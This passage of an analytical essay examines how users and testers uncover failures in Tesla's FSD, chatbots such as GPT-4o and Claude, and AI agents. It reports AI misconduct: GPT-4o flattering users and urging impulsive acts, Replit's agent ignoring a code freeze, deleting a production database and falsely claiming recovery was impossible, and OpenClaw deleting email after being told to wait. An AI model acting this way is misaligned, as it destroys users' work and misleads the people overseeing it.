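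The denominator is too big because it includes every car that has ever had FSD, even for a free trial. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, gives Tesla's number of paying FSD users as 1.48 million in mid-2026. That is about half the number of cars in the investigation, and some of those users live outside the United States. Cars are also a poor denominator because one owner may use FSD for 50 miles a day and another for 50 miles a year. For red lights, the best denominator would be the number of red lights that cars encountered while FSD was driving.

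By 3 December the agency had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and the four media reports. Complaints had risen by 41% in eight weeks, but this doesn't mean FSD had become worse. Owners could learn from news of the investigation that someone was collecting such reports, and investigators may have found older complaints they had missed before they knew what to look for.

The reports are enough to justify an investigation, even without a failure rate. Six of the crash reports describe a car that ran a red light with FSD engaged and hit other vehicles.

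### What the owners could not see

The driver of a Level 2 car is legally responsible for obeying red lights, so Tesla could argue that every violation is the driver's fault. NHTSA therefore asks whether FSD's unexpected actions "forestall the driver’s supervision", that is, whether an attentive person would have had enough warning and time to prevent the violation.

Some of the cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the intersection. A driver has good reason to relax once the car has stopped, so this failure may be harder to catch than a failure to slow down at all. Sina's article says investigators inferred that FSD had seen the light correctly and made a bad decision. The opening document doesn't draw that conclusion, and it mentions complaints that the car failed to detect or display the right signal. From the driver's seat, a car that misreads a red light as green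 looks much the same as one that reads it correctly but goes anyway. The central screen helps somewhat, but it doesn't show everything the software uses.

The December request asks for the missing information. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It should include how the software classified the signal, what action it planned, what warnings it gave, whether it rated the driver as attentive, and when the driver steered, braked or accelerated. Tesla must also say whether an attentive driver could have intervened. For every incident, including those without a crash, it must give the software and map versions. The agency also wants monthly totals of miles driven with FSD engaged, which would allow incidents to be counted per mile.

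Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply. On 12 January it told NHTSA that a keyword search had produced a large number of records, of which 8,313 still needed checking by hand at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla said the search had returned many records unrelated to any violation, so 8,313 is not a count of violations. For the most detailed questions, Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week, a rate at which 80 incidents would take eight weeks.

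Electrek (2026) reported that NHTSA first gave Tesla until 23 February, and then until 9 March for crash data such as video and recordings from the vehicles' internal networks. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for Tesla's list of software changes to 13 April. In another memo, also titled *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), NHTSA let Tesla deliver the incident timelines and supporting data in stages up to 17 April.

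In early September 2026, PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina. This isn't unusually slow. NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in glare, fog and dust in October 2024 and moved it to the next stage, an engineering analysis, 17 months later. At the same pace, PE25012 would reach that stage in March 2027. Meanwhile, Tesla has released several new versions of FSD, so the findings may apply to software that few people still use.

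The public also learns very little about fatal crashes from owners' clips, because a driver who dies can't post the video and the family may not know that the driver-assistance system was on. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) found 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in federal records for July 2026, the most in any month. Four were fatal, and the public had not connected any of them with Autopilot or FSD. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

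These federal records show that a system was reportedly engaged, but not that it caused the crash, and redactions make it hard for outsiders to learn more. There is no published mileage for July, so the record high that month could reflect more driving with the systems on, worse performance, or both.

### The child dummies

Owners mostly find failures by accident, whereas a staged test lets the tester choose the conditions and repeat them. But the tester can also choose conditions that hardly any car will meet, or leave out the runs that didn't go as planned.

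The Dawn Project's founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs a company that sells safety-critical software, including to carmakers, and campaigned against FSD as a candidate for the US Senate in 2022. In a test the group published that August, a driver accelerated a Model 3 to about 40 mph on a California racetrack and switched on FSD Beta. The car drove between two rows of traffic cones toward a motionless child-sized dummy and hit it repeatedly, at an average of about 25 mph.

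Electrek objected that the published video didn't show FSD engaged. The objection was fair, because a human driving a car into a dummy proves nothing about FSD. The Dawn Project had a signed statement from the driver and released more footage, in which the system appeared to be on. It should have published the full footage originally, since the test depended on it.

In its letter demanding the video's removal, Tesla also argued that the tests ignored independent agencies' results and customers' experience. Agencies such as Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, test whether Teslas brake for child-sized dummies, but they test automatic emergency braking, a separate function from FSD. Good results there show that the car can detect a child in those conditions, but not that FSD Beta would have stopped on this track.

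The scene was artificial. Children rarely stand motionless in the middle of a lane of cones, and a cheap dummy may look less like a person to the cameras than the moving dummies that safety agencies use. These differences matter more for the claim that FSD runs over children than for the claim that it may drive into a child-sized object directly ahead, because a car should avoid such an object however its software classifies it.

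In the best-known of the fans' tests with real children, Tad Park, a Tesla investor, drove a car with FSD Beta toward one of Park's children standing in the road and then toward another crossing it. The car stopped both times. Park told CNBC that the car never went faster than eight miles an hour and that Park was ready to brake. NHTSA warned people never to test vehicle technology with real people, especially children.

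Park's result doesn't contradict the Dawn Project's. With the same braking force, stopping distance increases with the square of speed, so a car needs 25 times as far to stop from 40 mph as from 8 mph. With hard braking on a dry road, that is roughly 75 feet compared with 3. Also, a car that failed to stop for one child in ten would still have an 81% chance of stopping twice in a row. Even one such test with a child would be hard to justify, and running enough of them to estimate a failure rate would be far worse.

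In a proper repetition, a neutral party would have run the test at the same speed with a similar dummy. The Dawn Project repeated the idea itself in Austin in June 2025, when it showed a Model Y with a later version of FSD passing a stopped school bus with flashing lights and hitting child-sized dummies eight times. This suggests that the original result wasn't a quirk of one version. But the tester and the motive were the same, so it is weaker confirmation than a result from someone who expected the car to stop.

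### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, an engineer with one of the largest science channels on YouTube, published the video *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?* He compared a Tesla Model Y, which relies on cameras, with a car that used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In the most famous scene, the Tesla drove at about 40 mph through a wall painted to look like the road behind it, while the lidar car stopped.

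Despite the title, Rober used Autopilot, not FSD. The two shared cameras but ran different software, so the result can't show what FSD would have done. Viewers noticed that Autopilot seemed to be off at impact, and Rober released the raw footage, which showed that it had been on seconds earlier. The cutoff doesn't necessarily excuse the system. In an earlier investigation of 16 crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, NHTSA found that Autopilot had, on average, stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, when a driver could do almost nothing.

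Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, supplied the other car, which led some Tesla fans to dismiss the video as an advertisement. Rober denied that Luminar had paid for the video, and a payment would not have changed what the Tesla did in the take shown.

Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, built a similar wall soon afterwards and tried it with FSD on two vehicles. Together with Rober's test, these were the results:

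| Tester | Vehicle | System | What happened at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y | Autopilot | Drove through it |
| Paul | Model Y with older hardware | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Did not stop, so Paul braked |
| Paul | Cybertruck with newer hardware | FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped |

Paul's test addressed the objection that Rober had used the wrong system. One version of FSD on older hardware also failed to stop before the driver intervened, but a newer combination of software and hardware could stop, so supporters and critics could each post the result they preferred.

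The comparison doesn't show why the Cybertruck did better, because the vehicle, cameras, computer and software all changed. Testing two versions of FSD on the same vehicle would have isolated the effect of the software. Paul's wall also differed from Rober's, and small differences in the paint, light or angle could greatly affect how a wall appears on camera.

Nobody is likely to meet a wall painted like a road, so this test is weak evidence about ordinary risk. Its purpose was to find a situation in which cameras alone fail, and it succeeded for the system Rober tested. Rober's less famous tests, in which the Tesla hit a child-sized dummy in thick fog and behind a heavy spray of water, are closer to real driving. The comparison with lidar makes the Tesla look worse than an ordinary driver, who could not have seen the dummy through the fog either, though a sensible driver would have slowed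 down before entering it.

NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility concerns a similar failure on public roads. According to Sina, the agency believes the software did not recognise in time that the cameras' view was impaired and gave drivers too little time to react. The investigation became an engineering analysis in March 2026, when it covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, including the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2023. NHTSA estimated that an update Tesla introduced in June 2024 might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

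## Chatbot failures that users noticed first

Chatbot failures can be harder to notice than a car's failure to stop for a red light, because one flattering or careless answer looks much like an ordinary one. The fault becomes clear only when many people compare their answers. Users already made such comparisons with other software before chatbots became popular.

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the process by which ordinary users notice, investigate and publicise harmful system behaviour. "Ordinary" refers more to how they came across the problem than to what they know. One of the paper's 15 cases began when Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement linking it with an arrest record.

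An audit typically starts when somebody notices a problem while doing something else. They tell other people, who propose explanations and test them. If the audit succeeds, the company fixes the problem, but many audits stop long before that.

### Testing Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a researcher, tweeted about a Black colleague whom the video-calling program Zoom had erased from the picture, apparently because it did not recognise his face. Madland's screenshot showed the two men side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. Twitter cropped wide pictures with a program that predicted where people would look first and centred the preview there. When Madland flipped the screenshot so that the men changed sides, the preview still showed Madland.

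Thousands of people joined in testing Twitter's image-cropping program. One user put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, so the user swapped it with Obama's blue one, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer explained in the discussion that the program did not use facial recognition.

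Flipping the picture and swapping the ties were sensible ways to test whether position or tie colour mattered, but they couldn't show that the program favoured white people in general. Shen and colleagues point out that some failures need only one example, such as Google Photos labelling Black people "gorillas". But a preview of a long picture has to leave somebody out, so a charge of bias depends on whom the program chooses across many different pictures. Repeating the same picture adds no evidence, because the program always crops it the same way.

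Twitter had run a comparison of this kind before launch. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes 200 trials for each pair of groups, which showed no racial or gender bias. After the complaints, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran 10,000 trials for each pair, using photographs of celebrities. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the results as differences from an even split, which work out as follows:

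| Who was in the picture | How often the program chose the first |
|---|---|
| A woman and a man | 58% |
| A white person and a Black person | 54% |
| A white woman and a Black woman | 57% |
| A white man and a Black man | 52% |

If the true figure for race was 54%, a test with 200 trials had about a 20% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For gender, the chance was about 60%. Twitter's original test may therefore have missed the bias because it was too small, although it also used different photographs.

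The users were right that the program favoured white people, but their examples made the bias look much larger than it was. The two most famous examples both compared a Black man with a white man. Given random celebrity photographs of one of each, the program would have chosen the Black man 48% of the time, but people had little reason to share a preview that showed Obama.

One user tested 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background and found that the program favoured the Black faces. Yee and colleagues suggest that the program was responding to contrast, since most of their celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. They call this speculative, but another of their tests is consistent with it. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining two, the preference among men switched from white to Black. So "prefers white faces" described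 the failure poorly, and a developer who took it literally might have fixed the wrong problem.

Users had also complained that the program cropped pictures to women's bodies. In 2019 a preview of a VentureBeat article cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, and found that the crop missed the head in no more than three from each group. In those, the program usually picked out something like a badge or the number on a sports shirt. This is fair evidence against a general tendency, but each of these photographs showed one person, whereas VentureBeat's picture showed four.

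Users' tests led Twitter to begin showing standard photographs in full on phones. Twitter had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, a reason that would hold even if the cropping program had chosen each group exactly half the time.

### Where people look for problems

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how people search for harmful behaviour when asked to. They interviewed 23 people, who searched Google Images for subjects such as a librarian, a thug or a wedding and then chose searches of their own. For the next two weeks, participants kept a diary of possible problems in any software they used. Twenty-two of them submitted 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Participants earned $5 for each of their first six reports but submitted more than seven on average, so money wasn't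 the only motive.

Participants often noticed more than the researchers had. The researchers expected the wedding search to show mostly Western ceremonies and heterosexual couples, and participants also noticed that it left out disabled people. Many drew ideas from personal experience. One, who described themselves as plus-size, noticed how little body sizes varied in pictures of a "group of people". Another searched for "maid" because of the film *The Help*.

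People who look for biases they have met or heard about will tend to miss others. They also disagree about what they find. For "beautiful woman", one participant thought every race was represented and another saw no variety in skin tone. A third didn't count all the makeup as a bias because they thought women should wear it, a view they traced to their mother. Twice as many women as men took part, and nobody described themselves as very conservative, so a different group might have sent in quite different reports.

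The reports were also hard to interpret. Only 84 of the 160 gave any indication that an algorithm was responsible. When a group of participants later discussed a report that YouTube kept recommending videos by male game developers, they wanted to know the user's search history and whether personalised advertising was on.

Google Images shows a grid of results, which helped participants see patterns. Patterns are harder to see with a chatbot because it gives one answer at a time. A user who suspects a pattern has to ask the same thing repeatedly or find out what answers other people got. Some online communities do this systematically, including groups that probe models' safeguards and publish the weaknesses they find.

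### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users complained that the updated model was fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. In one widely shared screenshot, ChatGPT told a user that a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and encouraged them to invest $30,000.

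Such an answer could do harm if someone invested money because of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, but none of the offline tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand had said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the A/B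 test over their impressions.

The A/B tests were a weak check on this update. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests also judged the update by those ratings. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, a test that measures approval will make the flattery look like an improvement.

This may explain why users approved of the model in the test and complained about it a few days later. A compliment in a single answer is pleasant and might be deserved, but people scrolling through other users' screenshots see that everybody is getting the same one. The screenshots couldn't show how common the worst answers were, but OpenAI could check its own data. It spent two days monitoring early use, including users' feedback, before it acted. Its account doesn't separate the influence of the public posts from that of its own data.

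The case also supports vibe-testing, at least when experienced people do it. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions. He is right about this update, but always letting testers' impressions prevail would be risky without knowing how often they feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

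It is also unclear what the testers were looking for. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that they were told to focus on tone and style, whereas OpenAI wrote only that some of them were more concerned about these. If they were told to do so, their failure to mention sycophancy means less. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

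### Claude's bad August

Anthropic's Claude models got worse in August 2025 without any new release. Anthropic's explanation, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes three faults in the systems that run the models. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. Late in the month, a second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, a compiler bug could make the system discard the most probable next word.

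The routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

The 30% figure includes users who had only one misrouted message. If a steady 0.8% of messages were misrouted, each independently of the last, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one after about 45 messages. But the messages weren't independent. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have follow-ups sent there too, so some users had many misrouted messages while most others had none. One programmer could reasonably insist that Claude had become useless while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

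This kind of fault is hard to detect in an average over all requests. Suppose sending requests to the wrong server lowers the share answered correctly from 80% to 60%. (Anthropic gave no such figure.) If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. A company that runs 1,000 test questions before and after the fault begins would nearly always see a larger difference by chance. Even if 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by only 3.2 points, and the same test would miss that drop about half the time.

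McAllister also explains that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which made the tests even less sensitive. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. The complaints were inconsistent because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

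Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a more basic criticism from Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code). The test Anthropic showed for the compiler bug only printed the results.

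In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. It also denied ever deliberately lowering quality because of demand, which many users had suspected it of doing. Outsiders can't check that denial, but the bugs are enough to explain the reported symptoms. Users had noticed a real decline, but many had guessed its cause wrongly.

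### Claude Code in 2026

Much the same thing happened the next spring, though this time one of the causes was deliberate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Faster answers, but users found Claude Code less intelligent |
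| 26 March to 10 April | Introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| 16 to 20 April | Told the model to keep its messages short | Slightly worse code |

Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but had trouble telling them from the usual complaints. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported anger at the company's perceived lack of transparency. An AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" by the company's replies.

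The idle-session bug shows how users can find problems that formal tests can't easily reach. Automated tests normally run from start to finish, without the breaks that programmers take during a session. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic's staff also used Claude Code, but often in internal versions, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. The company says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

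Users could hardly have detected the effect of the April instruction by themselves. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the model's instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a user would need to run roughly 2,900 tasks before the change and as many after it to have a good chance of detecting the drop. The instruction lasted four days and arrived on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which would have confused any comparison.

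Only the first two changes overlapped, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) describes all three as overlapping. Between 10 and 16 April, none of them should have affected anyone with an up-to-date version. A user who complained on 12 April may have been running old software, describing problems from the previous week, or getting poor results by chance.

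Willison (2026), in *24th April 2026*, concluded that the complaints were grounded in real problems but that the models were not to blame. This is correct, but too generous to Anthropic about its March decision to lower Claude Code's default effort. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, yet it made this change after its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting, in exchange for speed and lower usage. It announced the change in the program and let users reverse it, but most kept the default. Users who said that Anthropic had knowingly made Claude Code less capable by default were right about this change, but the bug was unintentional.

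### Screenshots that mislead

A screenshot of a chatbot is easy to fake, because anybody can edit the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it. Unconfirmed complaints may therefore be false, even though companies have confirmed a few others.

In May 2024 Google started putting AI-written answers above its search results in the United States, and screenshots of terrible ones spread quickly. Some were genuine, including advice to use glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. Others were fake but believable, because the real answers were so bad. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, wrote that the supposed answers about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant had never appeared.

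Failing to reproduce an answer doesn't prove that it was fake. The company may have fixed the problem, or the failure may be rare. If a chatbot gives a bad answer one time in 20, somebody who tries the same question ten times still has a 60% chance of never seeing it.

A genuine screenshot can mislead by leaving out what came before. If a user asks a chatbot to play a villain and captures only the fifth reply, the villainy looks unprompted. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day on Twitter. Some of Tay's worst tweets repeated text that users had told it to repeat, though people usually remember it as a program that learned racism from its users. Microsoft still shouldn't have released a bot that would repeat anything in public, but that was a different failure from the bot composing those tweets itself. Today, saved instructions and memories of old conversations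 can also affect a reply without appearing in the screenshot, and the person posting it may have forgotten about them.

### Bad luck that looks like decline

A false alarm can start without any dishonesty. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of tasks, never changes, and has 100,000 users who each give it 20 tasks a day. On any given day, about 7,500 of them will see three or more failures instead of the usual one. If one in a hundred of these users complains online, there will be about 75 complaints a day that the model has got worse. If a rumour then spreads that the company has weakened the model, and one in twenty complains, there will be about 375.

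The fivefold increase would look the same as the start of a real fault. The jump in complaints about Claude on 29 August 2025 was associated with a real fault, and Anthropic could eventually confirm this because it had a record of its changes, which users lack. To detect a doubling of the failure rate from 5% to 10% with reasonable confidence, a user would need about 430 comparable tasks from before the suspected change and 430 from after it. Hardly any users have the earlier set, because they have no reason to collect it until something seems wrong.

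Collective testing doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Around 2011, small business owners began to suspect that Yelp, a review site, hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's forums and, by Shen and colleagues' count, later filed almost 700 lawsuits, none of which succeeded. Many owners had seen good reviews vanish after a sales call. But Yelp filters reviews all the time, so some will vanish after a sales call by coincidence. To test their suspicion, the owners needed to compare themselves with businesses that had bought advertising or had never received a call.

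Booking.com users chose the lowest mark for everything and proved that its hotel ratings could not fall below 2.5 out of 10. This got very little publicity. The owners on Yelp probably attracted attention more because their livelihoods were at stake than because their evidence was strong.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known dispute over whether a chatbot had got worse began in the spring and summer of 2023, when many users said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become lazier or less intelligent. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, replied that each new version was smarter than the last and suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more heavily. That can happen, but the explanation was also convenient for OpenAI.

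That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users took these results as proof that GPT-4 had gotten worse.

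Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither could identify primes. They concluded that the models were mostly guessing and that their usual guess had changed. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around the programs it wrote, which stopped the code from running but could easily be deleted.

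They argued more broadly that a model's behaviour, meaning what it does with a particular prompt, is different from its capability, meaning what it can do with a suitable one. Further training often changes behaviour without removing an ability, so a user whose old prompts stop working may get the old results back by rewriting the prompts.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, so the reply didn't refute the whole finding. The June score is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer, but the March version had evidently been doing more than that. The researchers traced part of the fall to a change in behaviour, as the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

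A chatbot's behaviour often matters most to people deciding whether to rely on it. If a company's software fed GPT-4's code straight into another program, the formatting marks around the code would have broken the process in June, even if the code itself was good.

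## Agent demonstrations and agent accidents

To find out whether an agent did a job well, the user has to check what changed in their files and accounts, which a recording of the agent at work seldom shows.

### What a recording of an agent leaves out

A chatbot's answer fits in a screenshot, but an agent may take hundreds of steps over several hours. If each step went right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruined the job, an agent would complete ten steps correctly 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. A clip of ten good steps would look much the same whether or not the whole job succeeded. Real agents fix some of their mistakes, so their chance of success usually falls more slowly than this.

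Editing can remove failed attempts as well as dull stretches. An agent that finishes a job one time in five has an 89% chance of finishing it at least once in ten tries, so a tester who makes ten tries and posts only a successful one will probably have a success to post, and viewers won't see the failures. Testers also help the agent by rewording the request, logging in to a website or telling it that it has gone wrong. Most people use agents this way, so the help isn't dishonest, but a viewer who plans to leave the agent alone overnight needs to know about it.

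An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compared it with Fo, another agent that was apparently the researchers' own, on a fixed set of errands. Fo completed 71% of the errands and OpenClaw 42%. OpenClaw's completion rate was also 8 to 23 percentage points below those of the base models in the comparison, partly because it lacked some necessary tools, such as a way to track an open task. A good clip of a model in one program therefore doesn't show that the model will do as well in another.

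Failed agent runs can look successful. *WildClawBench* (2026) examined 300 OpenClaw runs by five models and found that most failures ended in wrong or partial output rather than none. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark that checks what an agent changed, 95.4% of the unsuccessful runs included missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to tools such as calendars and email. An agent might write a good meeting invitation but never put it in the calendar, and a recording of the writing wouldn't show the failure.

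Users notice some damage only later. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw. One user complained that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", leaving placeholder code that does nothing. Another discovered that they had been paying for the agent to check 48 times a day whether it had anything to do.

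The researchers used a language model to label what each writer cared about and whether they got it. In posts about how well the agent did its task, writers got what they cared about 68% of the time, compared with 35% in posts about cost and 11% in posts about risk. These figures count posts rather than agent runs, and people may post about risk mainly when something has gone wrong. But demonstrations usually show how well the agent does its task, which is the part of the experience that users were happiest with.

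### AutoGPT and Devin

AutoGPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, was the first agent to attract a mass audience of hobbyists. The user gave it a goal, and it repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next step, carried out that step and sent back the result. Clips of it researching products and planning businesses spread within days. People who installed it often found that it got stuck repeating the same searches and ran up charges. One user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity and posted a video of it looking up nuclear weapons and tweeting, but it did no harm.

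A year later the start-up Cognition announced Devin. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, wrote that Devin could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Cognition also published a video of Devin doing a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and claimed that Devin could make money there.

Carl Brown, a veteran programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the original job advertisement. The client had asked for instructions for running existing software on Amazon's cloud service, and Devin never produced them. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, Brown also objected that Devin had generated errors in its own code. Fixing such errors looks impressive on screen, but a client wouldn't pay for it. The video and the advertisement were both public,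 so anyone could have compared them, but most viewers had no reason to look up the advertisement.

Devin did some real work in the video, but Brown complained that Cognition had misdescribed that work. Cognition's own measurements were more modest than the video. It reported that Devin resolved about 14% of the problems on a standard test made from real software bugs, a record at the time.

When Devin went on general sale for $500 a month, the research lab Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks (a test also described in Futurism's *Blame Devin*). Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. TweakTown's "fails 85%" counts the inconclusive tasks as failures. With only 20 tasks, the true success rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 38%, so the result is consistent with Cognition's 14% but doesn't confirm it precisely.

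Agents are far more capable now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied contributions to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated those times. The contributors were also directing the agents, so the findings don't measure what an agent can do alone. But nobody could have done comparable work with AutoGPT, and the old clips of it looping are useless as a guide to today's agents.

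### The deleted database at Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language. He posted about the experience throughout, and The Register's article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), follows the posts in order. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, although it had charged him an extra $607.70 in three and a half days. The next day he accused it of inventing data to hide bugs, and it then deleted his database.

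Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. The agent then told him it had destroyed every version and that recovery was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed in a post that the agent had deleted production data, meaning the data behind the live app, and said this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). The agent could do this because Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running the app, as heise's *Artificial intelligence* explains.

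Much of the rest of the story comes from the agent's own messages, which are poor evidence. In Lemkin's screenshots, it wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. Taken literally, this means the database looked empty before the command that supposedly emptied it. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, though the app was nine days old, and it was wrong about the rollback. When asked why it did something, a language model produces a plausible explanation that may not describe what happened. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a message instead of relying on it.

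Retellings exaggerated the accident. Gil correctly wrote that the agent had deleted a database, but the article's headline was *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back. It also describes the agent as fabricating data to cover up the deletion, but in The Register's account, Lemkin had complained of invented data before the deletion, and a database of 4,000 fictional people was a separate error. According to heise, Lemkin himself played down the damage because the app was a demo, though the data were real. He had still lost about 100 hours of work.

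Accounts differ even on the context of Lemkin's most quoted detail, that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The Register puts it after the story of the fictional people, while SaaStr's own article ties it to the code freeze.

Within days, Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and production, improved its restore function, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and announced a mode for planning without changing anything. The Stack pointed out that the documentation had already described how to roll back database changes, so the agent's lack of access to it had been part of the problem. SaaStr welcomed the changes but didn't think they would enforce a code freeze.

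According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. But if the agent deletes a table from the development database, publishing the app can delete the same table from production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection now depends partly on the user reading the warning.

Lemkin went back to building apps this way. SaaStr later reported more than 12 of them, with over 800,000 uses, and he called himself "a mass convert". Anyone who had followed him only until 17 July would have trusted the agent too much. People who remember only the deletion may avoid a product that has since changed.

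### OpenClaw and the inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don’t action until I tell you to", TechBriefly (2026) reported. It started deleting messages, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Fortune (2026) wrote that for one day she was the most talked about person at Meta.

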